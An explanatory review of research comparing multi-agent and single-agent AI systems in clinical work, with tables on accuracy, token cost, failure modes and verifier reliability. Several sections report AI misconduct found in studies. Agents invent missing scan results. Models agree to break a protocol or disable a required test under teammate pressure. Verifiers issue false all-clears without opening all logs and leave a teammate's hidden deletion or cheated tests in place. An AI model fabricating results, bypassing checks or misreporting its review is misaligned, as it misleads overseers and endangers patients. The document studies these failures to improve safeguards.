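### Eighty tasks in one context

Hospitals also have a lot of routine work that involves no diagnosis. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, tested how well agents at the Mount Sinai health system in New York handled increasing amounts of this work. Each task involved finding cancer research abstracts in a collection of about 235,000, extracting details from a hospital discharge note, or calculating a drug dose. Each had one correct answer, and only an exact match counted.

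The single agent received a whole batch of 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 mixed tasks in one context. It had a search tool, a calculator and a tool for fetching notes, and could take up to ten turns per task. In the multi-agent system, an orchestrator sent each task to its own worker, which had only the tool for that task, and then merged the answers. Klang and colleagues ran ten batches of each size with each of four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B.

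The accuracy figures in the table pool all four models. The token figures are for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Tasks in the batch | Single agent, accuracy | Team, accuracy | Single agent, tokens | Team, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.1% | 90.6% | 25,000 | 3,700 |
| 80 | 16.6% | 65.3% | 3.9 million | 60,000 |

The team used up to 65 times fewer tokens than the single agent, although teams usually use more. It used about 750 tokens per task whether the batch was small or large. The single agent used about 5,000 per task in a batch of five and nearly 49,000 in a batch of eighty, probably because it reread its whole record at every step. The single agent in Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment did the same.

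Klang and colleagues attribute the team's advantage to dividing up the tasks. Each worker saw only what it needed for one answer, so unrelated tasks could not interfere. That explanation fits the results, but it does not require specialists. The study lacks a control in which a single agent with all three tools starts afresh for each task, which a short script could run by calling the agent eighty times. If that agent matched the team, separate contexts would explain the whole benefit. If the team still did better, a plausible reason would be that each worker was restricted to one tool.

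The results for GPT-4.1-mini suggest that the team's advantage came mostly from giving agents separate contexts. In batches of five, the single agent scored 96%, matching the team's best score at any batch size. In batches of eighty, the single agent scored 33.9%, while the team never scored below 91.4% at any size. If specialisation mattered much to this model, the team should have been ahead on small batches too.

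A simple loop might even have beaten the team, because it would have no orchestrator to overload. A worker with one task reads the same amount whether the batch contains five tasks or eighty, so its accuracy should not depend on batch size. Yet the team's pooled accuracy fell by 25 points as batches grew. The orchestrator is the most likely source of the extra errors, because it is the only part of the team that has to deal with the whole batch.

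Technical failures may also explain part of the single agent's collapse. Many large batches on Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B stopped early and returned no usable output. Llama 2 can process only about 4,000 tokens at a time, so a batch of eighty tasks with their notes and search results was unlikely to fit. If Klang and colleagues counted these runs as wrong, the 16.6% partly measures whether the batch fitted in the model's context. The models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026, and a current model would probably handle more tasks before its accuracy fell.

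For small batches, the team was slower. With GPT-4.1-mini it took about three times as long as the single agent on five tasks, but only a little over a third as long on eighty. (The paper gives these times in seconds, which would mean a day and a half for the team's batch of eighty. They are probably milliseconds.)

A hospital would rarely have a reason to put eighty unrelated requests into one context. The finding matters more for long jobs that accumulate clutter, such as working through every note in a patient's record. But those notes are related, and a worker agent that sees only one may miss a connection a single agent could find. Klang and colleagues chose tasks with no such connections, so their study doesn't test this trade-off.

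### Weaker models in the vote

A clinic with unreliable internet may need a system that runs on its own computers. In the preprint *Occam's Razor in AI-assisted complex diagnosis*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a clinic should install one open model or combine several. They tested five models on 915 complex cases from 28 specialties and compared them with two combined systems, one that took a vote and one that routed cases and weighted the models differently.

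The best single model was GPT-oss-20b, the smallest of the five. On a ten-point scale of diagnostic quality, it averaged 4.68, compared with 4.13 for the weighted system and 4.22 for human physicians. Its first diagnosis was right in 51.6% of cases, compared with 46.9% for the weighted system, a difference of 43 cases. It also scored higher for safety (5.50 versus 4.99) and took 30 seconds per case, while the voting system took 200.

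Cai and colleagues say the weaker models diluted the strong one's answers. Gemma3-27B averaged only 2.89, so including its answers could well do more harm than good. This qualifies the finding that diagnostic teams gain from mixing models from different companies. A mixture can help when the models are similarly good and make different mistakes, but a poor model mostly adds mistakes. A developer needs labelled cases to find out which models are good enough.

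The study is better evidence about combining models than about dividing work among them. Cai and colleagues call both combinations multi-agent systems, but the agents in them had no specialised roles such as retrieval or verification.

The study is also only loosely related to primary care. Its cases come from DiagnosisArena, a benchmark of complex cases, rather than from patients at a rural clinic. Its server had four Nvidia A100s, data-centre processors that few such clinics could afford. The advice to start with one good model is still sensible, since one model needs less hardware and less maintenance than several.

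### Evidence from real patients

No published trial appears to have compared a team of agents with a single agent in real patient care. The closest studies each test one AI system, and most use past records.

In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published a study of a single model in *Science*. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the tests included patients whom the hospital's emergency department had already treated. The researchers graded the model's diagnoses at three points, from the first assessment by a nurse to admission. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's o1, which was already old by then. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that it was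 right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The model worked from real records, but its answers did not affect anyone's treatment.

字母榜 describes a feasibility study at Beth Israel of AMIE, Google's conversational system for taking medical histories. In the study, 98 patients discussed their symptoms with AMIE by text from home and then saw a doctor, who could read the conversation or a summary beforehand. A physician supervised every conversation live. The study did not compare AMIE with a team of agents.

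Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital. Patients will receive their usual care and also interact with the panel. Researchers will compare the panel's conclusions with those of doctors who assess the patients independently. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft has not given a start date.

The planned study could show whether the panel stays accurate with real patients. It won't show whether the panel is better than GPT-5 alone unless Microsoft adds a group of patients who talk to the single model. Patients would have to be assigned to one system or the other at random, because the two would ask different questions and order different tests, and so couldn't be compared on the same conversation. To detect a difference in accuracy as small as the one on the journal cases (83.2% against 78.9%), a trial would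 need about 1,300 patients in each group. Far fewer would probably be enough to detect a difference in the cost of investigation as large as the one in the simulation.

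## Do verification agents stop errors or pass them on?

A verifier raises a team's accuracy when it catches mistakes and lowers accuracy when it sends back correct answers. An invented example shows how much the net effect depends on the share of mistakes the verifier detects.

### What a verifier is worth

Suppose a team of agents diagnoses patients in three stages. One agent gathers the right information in 95% of cases, another interprets it correctly in 90%, and a third draws the right conclusion in 90%. If the stages' errors are independent and any error ruins the diagnosis, the team is right in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 77% of cases. A single agent that is right 80% of the time would do slightly better.

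In this example, a verifier now checks each diagnosis once. It flags 60% of the wrong diagnoses and 5% of the correct ones, and the team redoes every flagged case. The second attempt is correct in half the cases that were wrong and 80% of those that were right. Of 1,000 patients, about 230 start with a wrong diagnosis. The verifier flags 138 of these, and the team corrects 69. It also flags 38 correct diagnoses, and the team replaces eight of them with wrong ones. If the verifier tends to miss the same errors as the team and flags only 15% of wrong diagnoses, the team corrects 17 and still introduces eight new errors.

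| Correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients | Three-stage team | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 770 | 800 |
| Verifier detects 60% of errors | 831 | 852 |
| Verifier detects 15% of errors | 779 | 807 |

The team matches a single agent with no verifier only if the team's verifier detects about a third of the wrong diagnoses. But a single agent with the same verifier outperforms the team at both detection rates.

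The calculation also assumes that no later stage repairs an earlier error, that nobody checks the second attempt, and that the verifier is equally good at detecting every kind of mistake. It counts only wrong final answers, whereas the 17-fold error amplification that Kim and colleagues reported measures wasted work. If the three stages tend to fail on the same difficult patients, fewer patients are misdiagnosed and the team does better than 77%. The team does worse if an agent is less accurate in it than when tested alone.

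### The best parts did not make the best team

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) found a large loss of this kind. The study used records of 2,400 real patients who came to a Boston emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall).

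Bedi and colleagues divided diagnosis into three successive tasks: requesting examinations, laboratory tests and scans; labelling each laboratory value as high, normal or low; and ranking the most likely diagnoses. Eight models each did all three tasks as single agents. In 26 teams, a separate agent did each task, and simple code passed the case from one agent to the next. The researchers used 20 cases to write prompts, half of the rest to find the best model for each task, and the other 1,190 to test every system.

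They then built a "Best of Breed" team from the winners, using GPT-4o to gather information, GPT-4.1 to interpret it and Gemini 2.0 Flash to diagnose. This team was right in 67.7% of the test cases. The best team, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash to gather and interpret information and GPT-4o to diagnose, scored 77.4%. The best single agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 75.6%.

The problem started with how the researchers chose the gathering agent. They scored each model by the share of guideline-recommended types of test it requested, divided by the number of tests it ordered, which favours models that order few tests. A model also had to request more than half of the recommended types. GPT-4o met this requirement when it worked alone, requesting 64% of them. In the Best of Breed team it requested only 46% and ordered 3.6 tests per patient, compared with 6.5 for the gathering agent in the best team.

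Once the gathering agent had finished, no other agent was supposed to order tests. When the diagnosing agent lacked a scan it needed, it often tried to order one anyway and then made up the result. Invented results appeared in 165 of the Best of Breed team's cases (13.9%), compared with 5 of the best team's. Of the 174 cases that the best team got right and the Best of Breed team got wrong, 81 involved invented results and another 63 involved too little information.

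Bedi and colleagues suspect that different models also communicate in incompatible styles. Teams with three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 74.8% for teams with two models and 74.3% for teams with one. But GPT-4o was the gathering agent in four of the six three-model teams and only two of the twelve two-model teams, so it may explain more of the gap than mixing models does. In the Best of Breed team, replacing only GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised accuracy to 73.2%, and replacing only the diagnosing agent with Llama 3.3 raised it to 71.9%. The team's weak gathering agent and its diagnosing agent, which invents missing results, evidently worked badly together.

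Tests of the separate parts did not show this because a model that does the whole job can order another scan when its diagnosis is uncertain, while a model that only gathers information has to predict what the next agent will need. The interpretation score was also a poor guide, since ordinary software can label a laboratory value as high or low.

The study gives a rare comparison of single agents and teams on the same models:

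| Model | Single agent | Team with this model in every role |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.4% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 74.3% |
| o3-mini | 63.5% | 77.0% |

Dividing the work between agents helped four models and hurt four. o3-mini gained the most because it ordered more tests. Working alone, it ordered almost none and diagnosed from the patient's history, but as a dedicated information-gathering agent it ordered more than five per patient. Instructing the single agent to order tests before diagnosing might have had the same effect.

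Across all the systems, teams were more accurate at diagnosis in 52.9% of head-to-head comparisons, which is close to chance. They were better at gathering and interpreting information, and their computing cost was lower in 77% of comparisons. The best team scored only 1.8 points higher than the best single agent, and that comparison favours the teams because the best was picked from 26 teams but only eight single agents.

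None of these teams had a verifier. Ordinary software could probably have caught many of the invented results by checking that every result the diagnosing agent mentioned was in the patient's record.

### Fourteen ways to fail

A wrong diagnosis doesn't show which part of a multi-agent system caused it. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which classifies failures using traces, the records of what each agent wrote and did. They read traces without fixed categories, described what they found and grouped similar descriptions, a method called grounded theory. Three annotators then independently labelled 15 traces to test whether the categories were clear, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.88). The researchers also built a language-model judge to apply the categories to larger numbers of traces.

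*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of failures in each group, taken from an early version of MAST that used more than 200 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. The table adds a clinical example of each group.

| Group | Failure modes | Share | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop | 41.8% | A diagnosing agent orders a scan although its role forbids it. |
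| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | 36.9% | The main agent leaves out that the patient is a child, and the searching agent doesn't ask. |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly | 21.3% | A reviewer approves a plan without checking that the scan it cites exists. |

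These are shares of the failures that annotators found, so they don't show how often teams fail. Most of the tasks were in programming and mathematics, and the proportions could be quite different in medicine. The last row also understates what a verifier could do, because a good verifier would also catch some specification failures, such as an agent inventing a scan.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied MAST to forecasting agents. In one pipeline, the later stages settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence. A longer pipeline with more agents did no more checking.

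### Small changes in intensive care

*When Teamwork Fails*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, stress-tested established designs for agent teams on predicting which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The agents had to combine several kinds of clinical data and saw no worked examples. The paper identifies three structural failures that compound one another and expose one flaw. As the teams became more complex, small changes to the input affected them disproportionately.

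One plausible reason is that each agent rewrites the case before passing it on. Suppose one version of a nurse's note describes a patient as "drowsy" and another as "sleepy but easily woken". A single agent reads either version alongside the blood results. In a team, the first agent's summary might mention reduced consciousness for one version and omit it for the other, so later agents would receive different descriptions of the same patient. A verifier that sees only the summaries could not detect the difference.

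In *AgentRx*, Al Jorf and Shamout also found that single agents made better clinical predictions than simple multi-agent systems and handled mixed data better. Their test, like the stress test, used real patients' data. Both results fit the earlier finding that teams of agents predicted deaths and readmissions less accurately than the best single language model.

### Agreement without checking

Medical agent teams often verify answers by discussing them, so the agents' agreement takes the place of a check. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined these discussions in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They ran six team designs, including MedAgents and ColaCare, on questions about medical text and images, for a total of 14,400 runs. A separate model read the agents' messages at set points and looked for ten kinds of failure. The table lists some of the main ones.

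| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| An agent repeats its first view without re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| A specialist gives only generic reasoning | 42.7% |
| The final answer rests on an agent's role, not on evidence | 28.8% |
| An agent reports something the text or image doesn't support | 16.6% |
| Contradictory claims remain unresolved in the discussion | 9.3% |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |

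The 98.4% figure is less serious than it sounds, because it counts any discussion with even one repetition, and repeating a correct view does no harm. But it does show that several rounds of agreement usually aren't separate checks.

Unsupported observations are more dangerous because later agents tend to build on them. In one case, an agent chose the right answer to a pathology question but mistook the specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents accepted that description, and the team unanimously settled on a wrong answer. In another case, a minority of the agents correctly saw enlarged ventricles on a brain scan, but the synthesis kept the majority's view that the ventricles were normal.

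Minority views were lost more often as discussions went on. The rate rose from under 4% when agents first combined their views to between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. Longer discussion may not be the cause, because designs such as MedAgents stop when everyone agrees, so disputed cases make up a larger share of the later rounds.

Medical experts reviewed a sample of 200 failures that the auditing model had flagged and confirmed about three-quarters of them, so the true failure rates may be somewhat lower. The tests also did not include teams with retrieval or other tools, which give agents more ways to check a claim.

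Newer models can still yield to a group. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, simulated a patient whose oxygen was falling after three failed attempts to insert a breathing tube. The emergency protocol forbade a fourth attempt, but a teammate asked for one. GLM-5.3 allowed it in 19% of runs when the teammate asked alone and in 42% when fifteen others supported the request. Claude Opus 5.5 never allowed it when the teammate asked alone, but did in up to 6% of runs when others supported the request.

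In a software task, a teammate asked the model to switch off a required test. Opus 5.5 agreed in 43% of runs when fifteen teammates supported the request and in 8% when fifteen were neutral. The difference came from support rather than team size. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never agreed, so the choice of model matters a great deal. A developer can also reduce the pressure by hiding from the verifier how many agents support an answer.

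### Verifiers that don't look

A verifier can also fail by not reading all the evidence. Wu and colleagues asked models to review test logs from up to sixteen teammates, one of whom had deleted entries to hide a forbidden change. With sixteen logs, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave false all-clears in 74% of runs. They opened only some of the logs, missed the deletion and reported that all the logs were clean. They never did this with four logs or fewer. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened every log. In control runs, the leading models always reported the deletion if they had opened the altered file, so the false all-clears came from leaving that file unopened rather than from misjudging its contents.

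*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) describes a similar problem in clinical work. Agents received 400 synthetic intensive-care records to build a classifier that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A team's safety score was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's on Claude Mythos Preview, and 36 points lower on Claude Opus 4.7. The teams tested their work less often and discovered harm less often. Only a combination of several of the tested remedies reliably brought the teams up to the single agent's level.

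A verifier can also detect a mistake without correcting it. Wu and colleagues gave models sessions in which a weaker model had already cheated or written a false record. The leading models handled 81% of these sessions properly, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In many of the failures on coding tasks, the model flagged the cheat but left it in place. A clinical verifier could likewise mention a wrong dose in its comments and still pass the plan, unless the software blocks any plan with an unresolved objection.

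### A different model as verifier

If a verifier runs on the same model as the agent it checks, the two are likely to share mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gained little from checking their own solutions, because they often favour answers that resemble their own reasoning. Verifiers from another model family often helped more. Stronger models were better at checking other families' work but worse at checking their own.

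Errors remain correlated even when the verifier comes from another company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model acting as judge therefore tends to accept wrong answers that it would also have given.

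Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the loss. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their combined evidence is worth about as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by giving each of five small open models two different prompts. The correlation between these judges was 0.21, so the formula gives 3.5. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time at picking the better of two responses, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

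These three models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Since each was wrong about 8% of the time, when one was wrong, a second was also wrong about 60% of the time. A verifier whose errors overlapped this much would detect about 40% of the first model's errors, while an independent one with the same accuracy would detect 92%. In the invented example, detecting 40% is just enough for the team to beat an unverified single agent. Errors in clinical work may overlap more or less than in this test.

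Hossain and colleagues also tried mixing strong models with weaker open ones, which made different mistakes. Eleven models together were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. On one set of comparisons, their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% for the three strong models alone. On a second set, about safety, the mixture was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the strong models. As with Cai and colleagues' diagnostic votes, adding models that make independent mistakes helps little if they make too many.

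A different kind of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and decision models, another type of automated judge, mark work against written criteria. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study covered only two decision models. The human markers also disagreed in some cases, so unclear criteria may explain part of the overlap.

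### Sources, dissent and referral

A verifier is less exposed to shared blind spots when it checks a claim against its source, because it doesn't have to know the answer. In the porphyria example, it only had to compare two drug names. The log experiment supports checking against the source, since the models caught the deletion whenever they opened the right file. Software can enforce this by rejecting a verdict until the verifier has opened every cited passage.

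Some errors remain even when a model is shown the evidence. In a small follow-up, Wu and colleagues gave the model that took over a session a list of its predecessor's changes. With the list, an improperly edited test remained in 1 of 18 runs instead of 17. But code that the predecessor had written to cheat a faulty test remained in 16 of 24 runs, compared with 22 without the list. The list helped much more when the change was plainly forbidden than when the model had to decide whether an odd line of code was legitimate.

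A verifier can also miss an error when it checks the final answer against another agent's description instead of the original source. If that agent has misread a scan, the answer will match the description, and more discussion would only repeat the false finding. Zhu, Gu and colleagues advise comparing the agents' stated findings with the original image or record and, if they differ, running the team again with corrected facts.

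The evidence for preserving dissent is less direct. Zhu, Gu and colleagues recommend showing clinicians the votes, the dissenting reasons and any unresolved contradictions, but they did not test whether this improves clinicians' decisions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debating agents were unanimously wrong far more often than independent ones. This supports at least recording answers before agents talk, because disagreement is a much more useful warning before the debate than after it.

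Some researchers think teams need more structure, not fewer agents. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, describes how one agent's error becomes another's trusted input. It cites a study in which structured peer review among agents cut ethical violations by 89%, and another in which decentralised teams contained local errors that spread through teams with a shared pool of information. These results are encouraging for safety rules, which a reviewer can apply one by one, but they don't show that peer review corrects a wrong diagnosis, where there may be no rule to apply.

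When a check fails, the team can decline to answer and refer the patient to a clinician. In Bedi and colleagues' study, the diagnosing agent should have reported that a scan was missing. In the invented example, a verifier that detects 60% of errors would refer 177 of the 1,000 patients to a clinician, and the team would be right on 89% of the rest. If the verifier detected only 15% of errors, it would refer 73 patients, and the team would be right on 79% of the rest. Referral has the same weakness as automatic correction, because the clinician never sees the errors the verifier missed.

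*Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* tested how human interventions affect diagnostic accuracy in simulated conversations between doctors and patients. People intervened at moments when the doctor agent's reasoning was easy to change. Correct interventions improved accuracy by as much as 40%, while wrong or biased ones reduced it by up to 6%. The 40% improvement is a best case because it assumes that the person knows which way to steer the agent, and a busy general practitioner assessing a rare disease may not know.

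### When the verifier has no examples either

A shortage of data in a field affects the verifier as well as the agents it checks. For example, a clinic with twelve cases of a rare muscle disease might have twelve treatment plans that its specialists approved but none that they rejected, so it can't give the verifier examples of plausible plans that are wrong. If the literature is thin or out of date, the verifier will probably also have the same gaps in its knowledge as the other agents.

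The clinic can't measure the verifier's detection rate either, because only the team's mistakes on labelled cases can be used to estimate it. A team that is right 77% of the time makes about three mistakes in twelve cases. If the verifier catches two of the three, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 99%, so the clinic couldn't tell the useful verifier in the example from the nearly useless one. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would take about 90 mistakes, which would need about 400 labelled cases. Counting the errors a verifier removes, as Liu and colleagues did with hallucinations, doesn't give the detection rate, because it doesn't show how many errors remain.

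An easier test is to plant mistakes. An expert could take correct plans and swap two drug names, change a dose or remove a warning, then count how many changes the verifier catches. Twelve plans with four changes each would give 48 known mistakes. The test would probably overestimate how well the verifier works, because planted mistakes are easier to spot than ones that come from the team's own reasoning. Even so, a verifier that misses half of the planted mistakes is not ready for use.

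Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how often judges err together and to choose a voting method. Their set had 100 labelled examples, more than many rare-disease clinics have. The procedure made no difference on the eight new collections they tried, because it chose a plain majority vote every time.

When there are few cases, a verifier that does nothing can go unnoticed. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) describes an early run in which the verification stage of its system, Cedar, failed without warning. Truncated output had disabled the stage, so Cedar's final probability was just its first estimate. The researchers found the fault only because they had planned mechanical checks on a pilot group before calculating any results. The scores alone would have been a poor way to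 detect it, since one of the study's tasks had only 34 patients with the outcome, too few to distinguish systems whose AUROCs differed by less than about nine points.

Mechanical checks are a good starting point for a clinic with twelve cases because they need no worked examples. Software can confirm that the verifier returned a complete verdict and opened each cited passage, that every quoted test result is in the patient's record, and that the drug names match. These checks don't show whether the treatment suits the patient, so a specialist has to read every plan until the clinic has enough cases to test a verifier on that question.
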